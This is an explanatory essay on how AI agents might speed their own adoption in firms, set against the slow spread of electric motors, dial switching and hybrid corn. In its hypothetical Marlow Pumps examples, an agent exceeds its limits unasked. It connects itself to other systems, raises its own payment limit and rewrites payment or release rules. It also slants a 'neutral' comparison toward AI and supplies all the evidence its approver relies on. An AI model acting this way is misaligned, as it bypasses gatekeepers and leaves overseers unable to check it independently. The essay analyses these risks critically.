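# When AI systems drive their own adoption inside organisations

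## What does it mean for an AI system to drive its own adoption?

An AI system drives its own adoption when its work or output leads an organisation to adopt it sooner, or use it more widely, than it otherwise would. Few older technologies have done this. When a company buys a payroll package, people have to sell it, connect it to the bank, get it past the security team and train the staff, and the package helps with none of this. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of this work themselves, because they can write code, draft a business case and answer a manager's objections.

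### The basic terms

Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as code, a web browser or a company's own software. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) describes agents as acting on people's behalf within defined operational boundaries. When an agent takes on a wider role, a person or an AI system has changed those boundaries.

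Adoption means an organisation's decision to use a technology, together with putting it to regular use. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the best-known book on how new ideas spread, defined adoption as only the decision to make full use of something new. But Rogers also argued for measuring adoption at the point of implementation, because a stated intention to adopt may never lead to use, which is why the definition here includes regular use. Diffusion is the larger process by which a technology spreads across people, teams, firms and sectors over time. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its being in regular use.

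Integration means connecting an AI system to an organisation's data, software, permissions and procedures. It sounds like a job for a programmer, and only part of it is. Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, lists six places where a capable model gets stuck on its way into a company:

- the data, which sit in different systems with no clear owner
- identity and access, since what the model may retrieve depends on who is asking
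- security and compliance
- governance, meaning monitoring, logs and a person who answers for mistakes
- the redesign of people's work
- the running cost

Costa works for an IT services company and built the list from consulting experience and other people's surveys, so it doesn't measure how much each item matters. It is still a useful inventory of the work.

A gatekeeper is a person, team or system that must approve a technology before anyone may use it or widen its role. In a company, this might be the security reviewer, the purchasing department or whoever holds the budget. It can also be software, such as an access rule that blocks any program without the right credentials.

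### How a firm adopts a tool

Rogers split the process into five stages: knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. An invented firm, Marlow Pumps, can illustrate them. It makes industrial pumps, employs nine people in its finance office, and is thinking about buying an accounts-payable agent. The agent would read suppliers' invoices, match each one to a purchase order and a delivery record, and prepare the payment for a clerk to release.

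At the knowledge stage, the finance director hears of the product and learns something about how it works. At the persuasion stage, she forms an opinion of it. Rogers used "persuasion" to mean the adopter's own change of attitude, which need not go the way a salesperson intended. People at this stage tend to trust others like themselves more than scientific evaluations, so she calls the finance director of a valve manufacturer. She then decides whether to adopt the product, usually after a small trial, such as a month on one supplier's invoices. At the implementation stage, Marlow puts the agent to work. Most of the integration happens here, when somebody connects the agent to the ledger, sets its permissions and rewrites the clerks' routine. At the confirmation stage, the director looks for signs that she chose well, and she may drop the product if she finds the opposite.

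So the decision to adopt comes in the middle of the process. Costa reads Rogers as showing that most failures happen after that decision. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, concludes that adoption in the narrow sense is only the beginning of deployment.

In organisations, the people who implement a new tool are often different from the people who chose it. Rogers found that adoption is generally fastest when a few people in authority make the decision, but that staff often get round such decisions during implementation. For example, Marlow's clerks can go on keying in invoices by hand for a year after their director signs the contract.

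For this reason Rogers described a separate sequence for organisations. First, somebody identifies a problem or comes across a product that might solve one (agenda-setting). People then test the product against the problem on paper, before anyone commits (matching). After the decision, the organisation alters the product and itself until they fit (restructuring), works out what the product is for as more people use it (clarifying), and finally stops thinking of it as new (routinising). *Adoption of an infection prevention and control programme* reports that the health service of Kiribati went through all five stages with an infection-control programme. Preparations for SARS in 2003 exposed the gaps, and the programme became an ongoing part of the health service's work.

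Rogers based this order of stages on only a dozen or so studies. The most convincing of them followed three innovations, each in eighteen American cities and counties, and found that the stages came in the expected order when the innovation arrived from outside the organisation, but overlapped and blurred when it originated inside. That exception deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an agent that is already running in the finance office and picks up new uses there looks a lot like the inside case. Its use may expand without anyone proposing a new product or signing a contract.

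### Three routes

An AI system could speed up its own adoption in three ways. It could do the integration work, which would mostly shorten the implementation stage. It could persuade the people who decide, which would affect the earlier stages, and also the confirmation stage if the system writes the monthly report on its own performance. Or it could make the decisions itself, as the gatekeeper for some class of purchases or permissions.

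The routes work quite differently, as Rogers's theory of how innovations spread helps to show. *Planned Behavior Change* (Harder and Warner, 2009) summarises the five characteristics that he says make an innovation spread quickly: an advantage over what it replaces, compatibility with existing needs and habits, low complexity, visible results, and the chance to try it before committing. All five concern how potential adopters perceive the product. An agent that writes a good connector to the ledger actually makes the product more compatible and less complex, and perceptions change as a result. An agent that writes a good sales pitch changes perceptions directly, and can do so whether or not the product deserves it. When an agent makes the decision in the director's place, her perceptions matter much less.

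Rogers warned technologists that innovations seldom sell themselves. David Scott Krueger's essay *The real AI deploys itself* argues that a sufficiently capable AI would be an exception. It could do the work of a team of superhuman scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists. AI companies could offer free AI consultants to plan the integration, and free one-month trials of an AI workforce. Krueger expects this to happen through company planning, market forces, individual people's choices or even the system's "own volition". The essay is about a hypothetical system at least as good as top human experts, and Krueger grants that ordinary frictions will still matter for less capable systems. His list of causes is also useful for present systems, because it separates what an AI system does from who or what set it going.

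### Three degrees of initiative

Each route can run at three degrees of initiative: on instruction, as a by-product, and unasked. Marlow's agent can show all three.

An AI agent can speed up its own adoption by following instructions. For example, a finance director tells an agent to write a connector between the warehouse's delivery records and the ledger, and then to draft a board paper on extending the agent to staff expense claims. The agent does both in a day, but the director chose each step.

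An AI system can drive its own adoption **as a by-product** of other work. Suppose expense claims have piled up, and a director asks an agent for a neutral comparison of three remedies: hiring a clerk, paying an outside bookkeeper, or using AI. The agent ranks AI first and underestimates its set-up cost. Nobody intended to promote AI, and the agent needs no motive to make this error, since a lean towards AI in its training text would be enough. The by-product can also be harmless. An agent that cleans up supplier records in order to match invoices also makes the next AI product cheaper to install, because that product needs clean records.

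**Unasked.** No one at Marlow has raised the question of who releases payments, but the agent's weekly report includes a proposal that it release payments under £500 without a clerk. Or suppose the agent has enough rights in the workflow software to change the rule on who releases payments, and changes it. Changing the rule is far more serious than proposing a change, because it bypasses the gatekeeper, who could still reject a proposal.

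Self-driven adoption is the general name for adoption that is faster or wider because of what the AI system itself does or says, and it covers all three degrees. AI-initiated expansion is narrower. It covers only the unasked cases, in which the system proposes or takes a wider role that nobody told it to seek. Crossing the routes with the degrees gives nine combinations:

| | On instruction | As a by-product | Unasked |
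|---|---|---|---|
| **Integration work** | Writes the warehouse connector that the director ordered | Cleans supplier records, which makes the next AI tool cheaper to install | Connects itself to the expenses system while working on invoices |
| **Persuasion** | Drafts the board paper on its own extension | Ranks the AI option too high in a comparison meant to be neutral | Adds a case for wider payment rights to a routine report |
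| **Deciding role** | Reviews small software purchases for the firm, its own add-ons among them | Assigns each job to whoever is fastest, so that its own share grows every month | Raises its own payment limit |

Some cases don't fit clearly into one column. If the director says "clear the backlog by Friday" and the agent connects itself to the expenses system to do it, it is unclear whether she asked for that step. A workable test is whether she would have recognised the step as part of her instruction had she seen it beforehand. The columns also don't rank cases by danger. An unrequested proposal in a weekly report may do no harm, while a director who instructs an agent to approve its own upgrades has created a problem even though the software took no initiative.

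### When people do the pushing

People, rather than the AI systems themselves, drive much of AI adoption. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a study of how practitioners describe their work with agents, found that senior leaders often encourage teams to rebuild products around agents. Staff also bring AI in themselves by opening a chatbot in a browser tab, and suppliers send salespeople and engineers to promote it.

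To drive its own adoption in the sense used here, an AI system must contribute to the work of adoption itself, by helping with the connecting, arguing or deciding. Good performance alone does not count, because working well helps any successful technology spread. Hybrid corn, for example, yielded about 20 percent more than the seed it replaced, and Iowa farmers adopted it partly because their neighbours told them so.

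Whether an AI system drove adoption depends on what would have happened at the same firm without its contribution. If Marlow's chief executive had already ordered every department to use agents by spring, the agent's favourable board paper changed nothing. If the connector would otherwise have waited eight months for a contractor, the agent saved most of that time. In real cases, people and AI systems will usually both contribute. When a supplier uses its own model to write connectors for customers, the supplier is driving adoption, and so is the model, acting on instruction. The system's effect is how much later or narrower adoption would have been if people had done its part, which outsiders can rarely observe directly.

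### Why forecasters and overseers care

Anyone who predicts when AI will change an economy has to add an adoption lag to a forecast about what AI will be able to do, and the lag can make up most of the total. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. The later date depends on economic deployment as well as capability. Some of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded, but Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, which still leaves a large gap.

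The natural evidence on how long AI deployment will take is how long earlier technologies took to spread. Anthropic (2025), the developer of Claude, notes that new technologies have historically taken decades to reach widespread use. But people had to do the work of adopting those technologies. If an AI system does part of that work, historical lags may overstate how long its deployment will take, though forecasters disagree about how much.

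The people who oversee AI worry about approvals. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, argue that most organisations still use AI inside workflows designed for a world without it. Microsoft's *Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place*, a summary of the same work, identifies forms, approvals and queues as the bottlenecks, and says that going further means delegating real authority to agents. That is a reasonable view of where the time goes, but some of those approvals exist to catch mistakes and fraud. Accounts payable is the textbook case for separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests a change may not also approve it. For example, a clerk who enters an invoice should not be able to release the payment.

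An agent can weaken this rule without breaking it. Suppose the director must approve any extension of the agent's role, and she does so carefully. The agent has supplied the cost comparison, the board paper, the test results for the new connector and the report on its own error rate. A human still approves the request, but almost everything she knows about it came from the system whose role would expand. The agent also chose which options to compare, and Rogers regarded that agenda-setting power as one of the greatest in any organisation. For her approval to work as an independent check, the director needs some evidence about the agent's costs and errors that the agent did not produce.

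## Why did earlier technologies take decades to spread through organisations?

Earlier technologies took decades to spread mostly because they often brought benefits only after an organisation had rebuilt much of what surrounded them, and the old arrangement still worked well enough to keep. This was true of electric motors in factories and automatic switches in telephone exchanges. By contrast, farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing much else, and nearly all of Iowa's farmers were using it within little more than ten years.

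### Electric motors in old factories

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, a single engine usually drove every machine. It turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. When the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room and sometimes in the whole factory.

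American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. In 1899, motors still made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Their share rose to 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This saved little because energy was only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, according to Devine. A motor that halved the energy bill would have cut total costs by 1.5 percent at most.

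The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order the work required. With no belts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building, and the lighting improved. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These firms had bought motors and were pleased with them, so the typical gain may have been smaller, though it was still far more than anyone could save on coal.

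Most factories still waited until the 1920s. The economist Paul David gave the best-known explanation in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". In its central passage, quoted by Pethokoukis (2023) in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, David blames "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". An owner with a sound steam-era building could add a motor cheaply, but getting the full benefit meant giving up a factory that still made money. Devine likewise found that few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, and that electricity companies had more success with firms putting up new buildings.

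David also pointed to a shortage of know-how. Somebody had to work out the details for each kind of factory, and it took years to build up a supply of experienced architects and engineers. Machine tools also changed slowly. In 1904 an engineer called for them to be completely redesigned around the motor, but a 1928 textbook described only a trend in that direction.

Factories also had to wait for cheap power. In 1909, they generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, say electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–17, when utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms. Prices fell partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build regional networks.

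Some suppliers tried to speed up adoption. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, which is close to the free AI consultants that Krueger imagines.

David and Wright report that American manufacturing output, relative to inputs of capital and labour, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity was only part of the reason. The United States had also ended mass immigration from Europe, hourly wages had risen by 50 to 70 percent relative to prices, and employers had new reasons to reorganise work. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other.

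Earlier technologies spread slowly mainly because organisations had to physically replace the technology they already used. The second obstacle was what economists call complementary investment, the spending on equipment, training and redesigned work that a new technology needs before it pays off.

### Ninety years at AT&T

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. The story goes that the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls. AT&T, the company that dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978.

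AT&T is a good case to study because it had few of the usual reasons for adopting a technology slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) point out in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that it had enormous scale, access to capital and its own equipment factory, so it didn't have to negotiate with a supplier. It also had a strong motive to automate, because operators made up more than half of its workforce and, in the late 1910s, its engineers expected automatic switching to cut the number of operators it needed by 70 to 80 percent.

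Adoption was slow partly because early automatic switches weren't good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced no worthwhile savings, and the switches didn't match human operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. The adoption lag was therefore closer to sixty years than ninety if it is counted from when the product became usable.

The other early difficulty was that much of the business depended on the operators. Besides connecting calls, they timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know the number. Before an exchange could go automatic, AT&T had to find other ways to do all of this. It also had to supply new handsets and directories, rewire exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. Local managers doubted that the machines would be reliable or save money. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Customers had to learn to dial, and some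 resented doing it themselves.

The telephone dial is a small example of these dependencies. In big cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial had only numerals. AT&T printed letters beside the numerals so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without the letters.

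They express the general point in a simple model. A firm carries out several activities, and each one combines its own task with a shared task, which at AT&T was connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the cost of an activity by α/2. The firm saves a further β when both tasks use the same kind of technology, whether manual or automatic. If the starting cost is 1, the cost of an activity is:

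- 1 − β if both tasks are manual
- 1 − α/2 if only the shared task is automatic
- 1 − α − β if both tasks are automatic

When β is larger than α/2, automating the shared task alone makes the firm worse off. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The firm's costs are then 0.85 under the old system, 0.90 if it installs only the new switch, and 0.65 if it changes everything. A manager who tries the switch on its own sees costs go up, even though a complete change would cut them by nearly a quarter. But a complete change has an installation cost for every task, which only a large enough market can justify.

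The model assumes that matching technologies save money but doesn't measure how much. Support for this assumption comes mainly from company records and partly from census data. After a city's first switch to dial, the number of operators fell by nearly half while the number of clerks and mechanics grew, as one would expect if some of the operators' work had moved elsewhere.

By the 1920s AT&T had a standard procedure for converting an exchange from manual to automatic switching, but it still took more than fifty years to convert them all. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this to the economics of small towns. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers, so manual switching became unmanageable in big cities while remaining adequate in villages. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in their sample had at least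 partly converted, compared with 7 percent of those ranked below 500th. The Depression and the Second World War slowed conversion, but not for long enough to explain the gap.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, but American regulation is unlikely to be the main reason it was slow to automate its exchanges, because other countries were slow too. Britain's state-run telephone service opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's took from 1912 to 1991. Since both services were state-run, they don't show how fast a competitive industry would have moved.

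### Why the costs come first

Factories and telephone exchanges both had to spend heavily before they saw much benefit. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021) is about how such spending affects productivity statistics. As Feigenbaum and Gross summarise it, the need for intangible investment (spending on things like training and new procedures) can delay the measured gains from a broadly useful technology and then produce a take-off in later years. The J is the shape of the graph of measured productivity, which dips before it rises.

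Suppose Marlow Pumps has 100 employees and sells £10 million of pumps a year. Suppose also that ten employees stop their normal work for two years to redesign procedures around a new system.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees on normal work | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Employees on redesign | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per year | £10m | £9m | £11.5m |
| Measured output per employee | £100,000 | £90,000 | £115,000 |

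In the first two years, productivity seems to fall by 10 percent because the ten employees are creating valuable new procedures that the accounts don't record as output. If the procedures are worth the £1 million a year that Marlow gives up to create them, true productivity hasn't changed.

From year 3 the statistics overstate the productivity gain instead. They count the whole £1.5 million improvement as a gain, but part of it is a return on the £2 million Marlow spent developing its procedures, which nobody counts as an input. At £1.5 million a year, Marlow takes sixteen months to recover that £2 million, until the fourth month of year 4. A director who judged the project at the end of year 2 would probably cancel it.

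The curve matters to forecasters, who may conclude from flat statistics that a technology is useless, and to managers, who have to wait for the dip to end. Electrification roughly fits the pattern. In Devine's figures, manufacturing output per unit of capital fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the following decade. But much of that fall came before 1899, when factories had few electric motors, so electrification can't explain all of it.

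### Corn and the role of persuasion

Hybrid corn needed much less of this investment. Feigenbaum and Gross cite it as an important technology that spread quickly without dramatic changes in farming practice. Ryan and Gross report in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that it left the experimental stage in about 1927 and that practically every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later. It is therefore a good case for seeing how much delay comes from persuasion and profit alone.

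Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, had an assistant, Neal Gross, interview farmers in two communities, 300 of them according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Their 1943 study found that farmers first heard about the seed from salesmen but were persuaded to try it mainly by neighbours. The farmers were recalling decisions from years earlier, so the details may be unreliable, though later studies in other fields found much the same.

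The economist Zvi Griliches was more interested in money. In a shorter account of a 1957 study, Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, showed that the share of land under hybrid corn followed an S-shaped curve almost everywhere, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The standard formula is

share at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

where *K* is the final level, *a* sets the starting date and *b* the speed. If *b* is 1 and *t* is in years, an area takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of its final level. If *b* is 0.5, it takes eight.

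Griliches then asked why the three quantities differed from place to place. The starting date depended mostly on supply. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the largest profits. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, so southern farmers were not responsible for most of that gap.

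Farmers switched to hybrid corn faster where they stood to profit more from it. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn wherever farmers grew them, so the gain in bushels was largest on land that already yielded the most. A 20 percent improvement adds 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 4 on land that yields 20.

Farmers were cautious, and hardly any planted all their corn land with hybrids at the first attempt. Each trial took a growing season. Griliches used these trials to explain part of why farmers adopted hybrids faster where they were more profitable, since people notice a large difference sooner than a small one. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016) adds that hybrid corn could not reproduce, which made the seed relatively expensive, especially during the Depression.

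Griliches thought the sociologists' variables, such as personality and education, influenced which farmers adopted hybrid corn first but averaged out across regions. That may be too confident, because he granted that poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together, which makes their effects hard to separate. His account and the sociologists' are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because a neighbour's harvest was a very good way to find out whether hybrid corn was profitable.

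The final level of adoption also varied. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids settled at about 30 to 60 percent of corn land because they weren't profitable on the rest.

### The average lag, and how it has shortened

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

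Comin and Hobijn's measure differs from the adoption lag inside an organisation. It runs from a technology's invention, when there may not yet be a usable product, to its first use in a country, which may be long before most firms there adopt it. By that kind of measure, dial telephones had arrived in the United States by 1919 at the latest, but AT&T took another 59 years to finish introducing them. Comin and Hobijn also inferred the arrival dates from the shape of each technology's growth curve, using an economic model.

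Adoption times varied widely around the average. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the mean was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39, so anyone who applies the average to a particular new technology should expect to be wrong by decades. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variance, and differences between countries for 18 percent. The draft also reported that adoption sped up throughout the two centuries it covered, so the trend began before computers and the internet.

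More recent work also finds that adoption lags have shortened. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including newer digital and renewable-energy ones. They found an average lag of 41 years overall, and that the lag fell from 50 years for the period before 1950 to 15 years for the period after 2000. The actual fall is probably smaller, because a technology invented after 2000 hasn't existed long enough to show a lag of forty years.

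Technologies that arrive faster aren't necessarily used heavily. Fink and his colleagues found that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do, although the gap shows signs of closing for the newest technologies.

### Which obstacles software could remove

The delays in these cases fall into five groups. Each includes some cognitive work (reading, reasoning, designing, writing or talking), which software could in principle do.

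| Obstacle | Examples | Cognitive work | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical connection | Switchboards that linked manual and dial exchanges; machine tools that could take a motor | Designing the connection, and building it if both sides are software | Making and fitting hardware |
| Complementary investment | Factory layouts, billing methods, telephone numbering, training | Plans, procedures and teaching materials | Construction, and the time people need to learn |
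| Persuasion | Farmers' doubts about hybrids; managers' doubts about dial | Explaining, answering objections, analysing trials | Waiting for trial results; trust in people one knows |
| Authority and law | Approval of telephone prices; town regulation of power companies | Preparing applications, checking rules, weighing the case | The right to decide |
| Physical replacement | Steam-era factories, handsets, exchange wiring | Planning and scheduling the work | The work itself, and the loss on equipment that still runs |

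Connecting new technology to existing equipment and systems has changed the most since AT&T's day. Fitting a motor to a lathe took metal parts, whereas connecting Marlow's accounts-payable agent to its ledger takes mostly code and permissions. The need to replace physical equipment has changed the least, but it matters less for a product that runs on computers a firm already has. The owner of a warehouse that needs new machinery before it can use AI would face much the same choice as the owner of a steam-era mill.

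Deciding whether to approve a price increase or a software purchase is entirely cognitive work, and a capable enough AI system could do it. But somebody has to give the system the authority to decide. A more capable model would not remove this obstacle by itself, because the institution would also have to change its rules.

Adoption was sometimes slow simply because the technology didn't pay. Hybrid seed didn't pay on dry land in western Kansas, and an automatic switch didn't pay in a village where one operator could handle every call. Better arguments wouldn't have changed that, but a lower installation cost might have. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, cheaper installation makes automation worthwhile in smaller markets. Software that does its own integration could make a large difference here, because a firm like Marlow may have too few invoices to justify months of a contractor's time but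 plenty to justify a few days of an agent's.

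## Would a capable enough AI escape those delays?

A capable enough AI would probably escape many of those delays, because it could do much of the connecting, planning and learning that firms once had to pay people to do. It would have less effect on delays that come from people deciding whether to trust it and what to let it do. Forecasters disagree mostly about how long those decisions would take once the AI was good enough.

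### The comparison with skilled immigrants

Forecasts of slow adoption usually rest on a comparison with earlier technologies, such as electric motors. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, instead compares advanced AI with skilled immigrants. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes his argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Byrnes asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" integrate into an economy immediately, and says advanced AI will be able to do the same things.

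An immigrant does most of the adapting herself. If Marlow Pumps hires an engineer from abroad, she learns the firm's software, asks colleagues how things work and finds out where she can be useful, so the firm doesn't have to rebuild the factory around her. Electric motors couldn't adapt, so factory owners had to pay people to fit the factory to the motor. An AI system that adapted the way the engineer does would need far less complementary investment.

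Byrnes means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any job a person can, rather than today's products. Patel sets the bar at completely automating 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. In the discussion of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes argued that economists tend to overlook AGI because they have one set of intuitions for labour and another for capital, and AGI would fit neither. A reader objected that economists aren't confused about this but don't expect AI to become that capable. Byrnes replied that he did not object to economists who say so openly.

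Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put forward an earlier version of this idea in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He forecast that within about four years AI could amount to a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could take on much as it would a person who works from home. Sarma and colleagues cite him for the view that such systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment bottlenecks. Aschenbrenner thanks Patel for "formative discussions" in his acknowledgements, so the two men's arguments probably aren't independent. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his dated predictions as of May 2026, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Adoption depends on institutions as well as machines, so that record is only partly encouraging for his remote-worker forecast.

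Patel goes further than Byrnes and argues that AI should be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb the skills its other copies had learned. Hiring people is also what economists call a lemons market: employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, and a bad hire is costly. A firm that had already vetted a model could start another copy of it.

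Companies hire people all the time despite the trouble. If AI were as capable as human knowledge workers, Patel argued, companies would be willing to spend trillions of dollars a year on it. They were spending far less in December 2025, so he concluded that the models lacked the abilities needed. He called the usual explanation, that technology spreads slowly, "cope", meaning a comforting excuse.

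Patel put the gap between AI companies' revenue and what firms would pay for human-level AI at four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. That looks too large. He says knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $10 billion by the start of 2026, so the factor is a few thousand at most. The gap is still enormous, but using it to show that AI falls short of human workers assumes that firms would quickly adopt AI that matched them, which is the claim in dispute.

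### Can an AI learn the job?

Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply missed why people are valuable. A person adjusts when the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, so nobody has to build a training programme for each small task in each laboratory.

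He had similar trouble with his own podcast. A model that picks clips from a transcript might do a seven-out-of-ten job, he said, but he couldn't coach it to improve as he could an employee.

Patel raised this with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. It reads the code and learns what it needs as it works. Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually good external memory, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have one.

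Patel's answer is hard to refute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit and unwritten. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, has also argued that much of what makes firms work is unwritten. Marlow's ledger might show that the firm always pays one foundry early, but it wouldn't show that the foundry's owner kept Marlow supplied through a steel shortage. Even an agent that had read every file in the company could move the payment to the due date to save some interest, without knowing that this would make the director furious.

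A capable agent could ask staff what it needs to know, and might interview all nine people in the finance office on its first morning. But it would learn only as fast as busy clerks answered its questions, and clerks who expect it to replace them may not tell it much.

Patel expects AI to take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do. Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving this within a year or two, and that AI could earn trillions of dollars even without it.

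### Files, copies and vetting

The advantages Patel lists also depend on permissions and trust. An AI can read all of a firm's files in minutes only if somebody lets it. A new clerk at Marlow gets a clerk's access, which excludes salary records, directors' emails and legal correspondence. An agent that read everything would have wider access than almost any employee, and the security reviewer would have good reason to spend a long time reviewing it. If Marlow gave it a clerk's access instead, approval would be quicker, but the agent would have less information to work with.

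Sharing between copies has limits too. Marlow would be glad for the copy in purchasing to learn from the copy in accounts, but it would not want a copy at a rival pump-maker to learn what it pays for castings. Narayanan and Kapoor note that firms hold much of their valuable knowledge as trade secrets.

Patel's case is strongest on vetting, because a firm that tests one copy learns something about all of them, which it can't do with people. Yet good results in one place may not carry over to another. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, repeats their example of a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Identical copies also share the same flaws, so a bad model at Marlow would cause trouble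 at every desk where it works, rather than at one desk as a bad clerk would. A careful firm might therefore reasonably vet a model for longer than it would vet a person.

### Amodei's case for fast but not instant

Amodei, whose company sells AI, expects it to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His main example was Claude Code. A developer can set it up easily, yet large enterprises adopt such products many months later than start-ups and enthusiasts do. The legal department has to review it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and somebody has to provision it for everyone. Leaders far from the AI industry have to decide that spending $50 million makes sense, explain it to the people two levels below them, and plan how to roll it out to 3,000 developers.

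An AI system could draft most of the paperwork for this, but somebody would still have to read it and agree to the $50 million.

Amodei also described a customer with an old program that checks software before release, and someone must rewrite it before the new tool will work. He said the model can do the rewriting, but the customer has to tell it to. An agent that spotted the problem and fixed it unasked would remove this delay, but it would also be rewriting one of the firm's release checks, which many firms would not want it to do without being asked.

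As evidence of speed, Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue, which grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, with another few billion added in January 2026. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026, but thought that powerful AI might sustain growth of three to ten times a year even from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars. Patel mentioned that people worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Starting from $10 billion, revenue would reach $50 trillion in less than four years if it grew tenfold each year, and in nearly eight years if it tripled. Neither growth rate is likely to last that long, but even the slower one is far faster than the spread of electric motors through American factories.

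Revenue is a rough guide to adoption because it measures what customers spend, not how much they have changed their work. It also rises when the models improve, even if approvals take as long as before. Most of Amodei's examples involve software developers, who are probably the easiest customers to win. Amodei said that enterprises were buying Claude Code much faster than they had bought plain access to Anthropic's models, and that many were shortcutting their usual purchasing process because the product was so productive. This partly supports Patel, since the same people approved a better product sooner.

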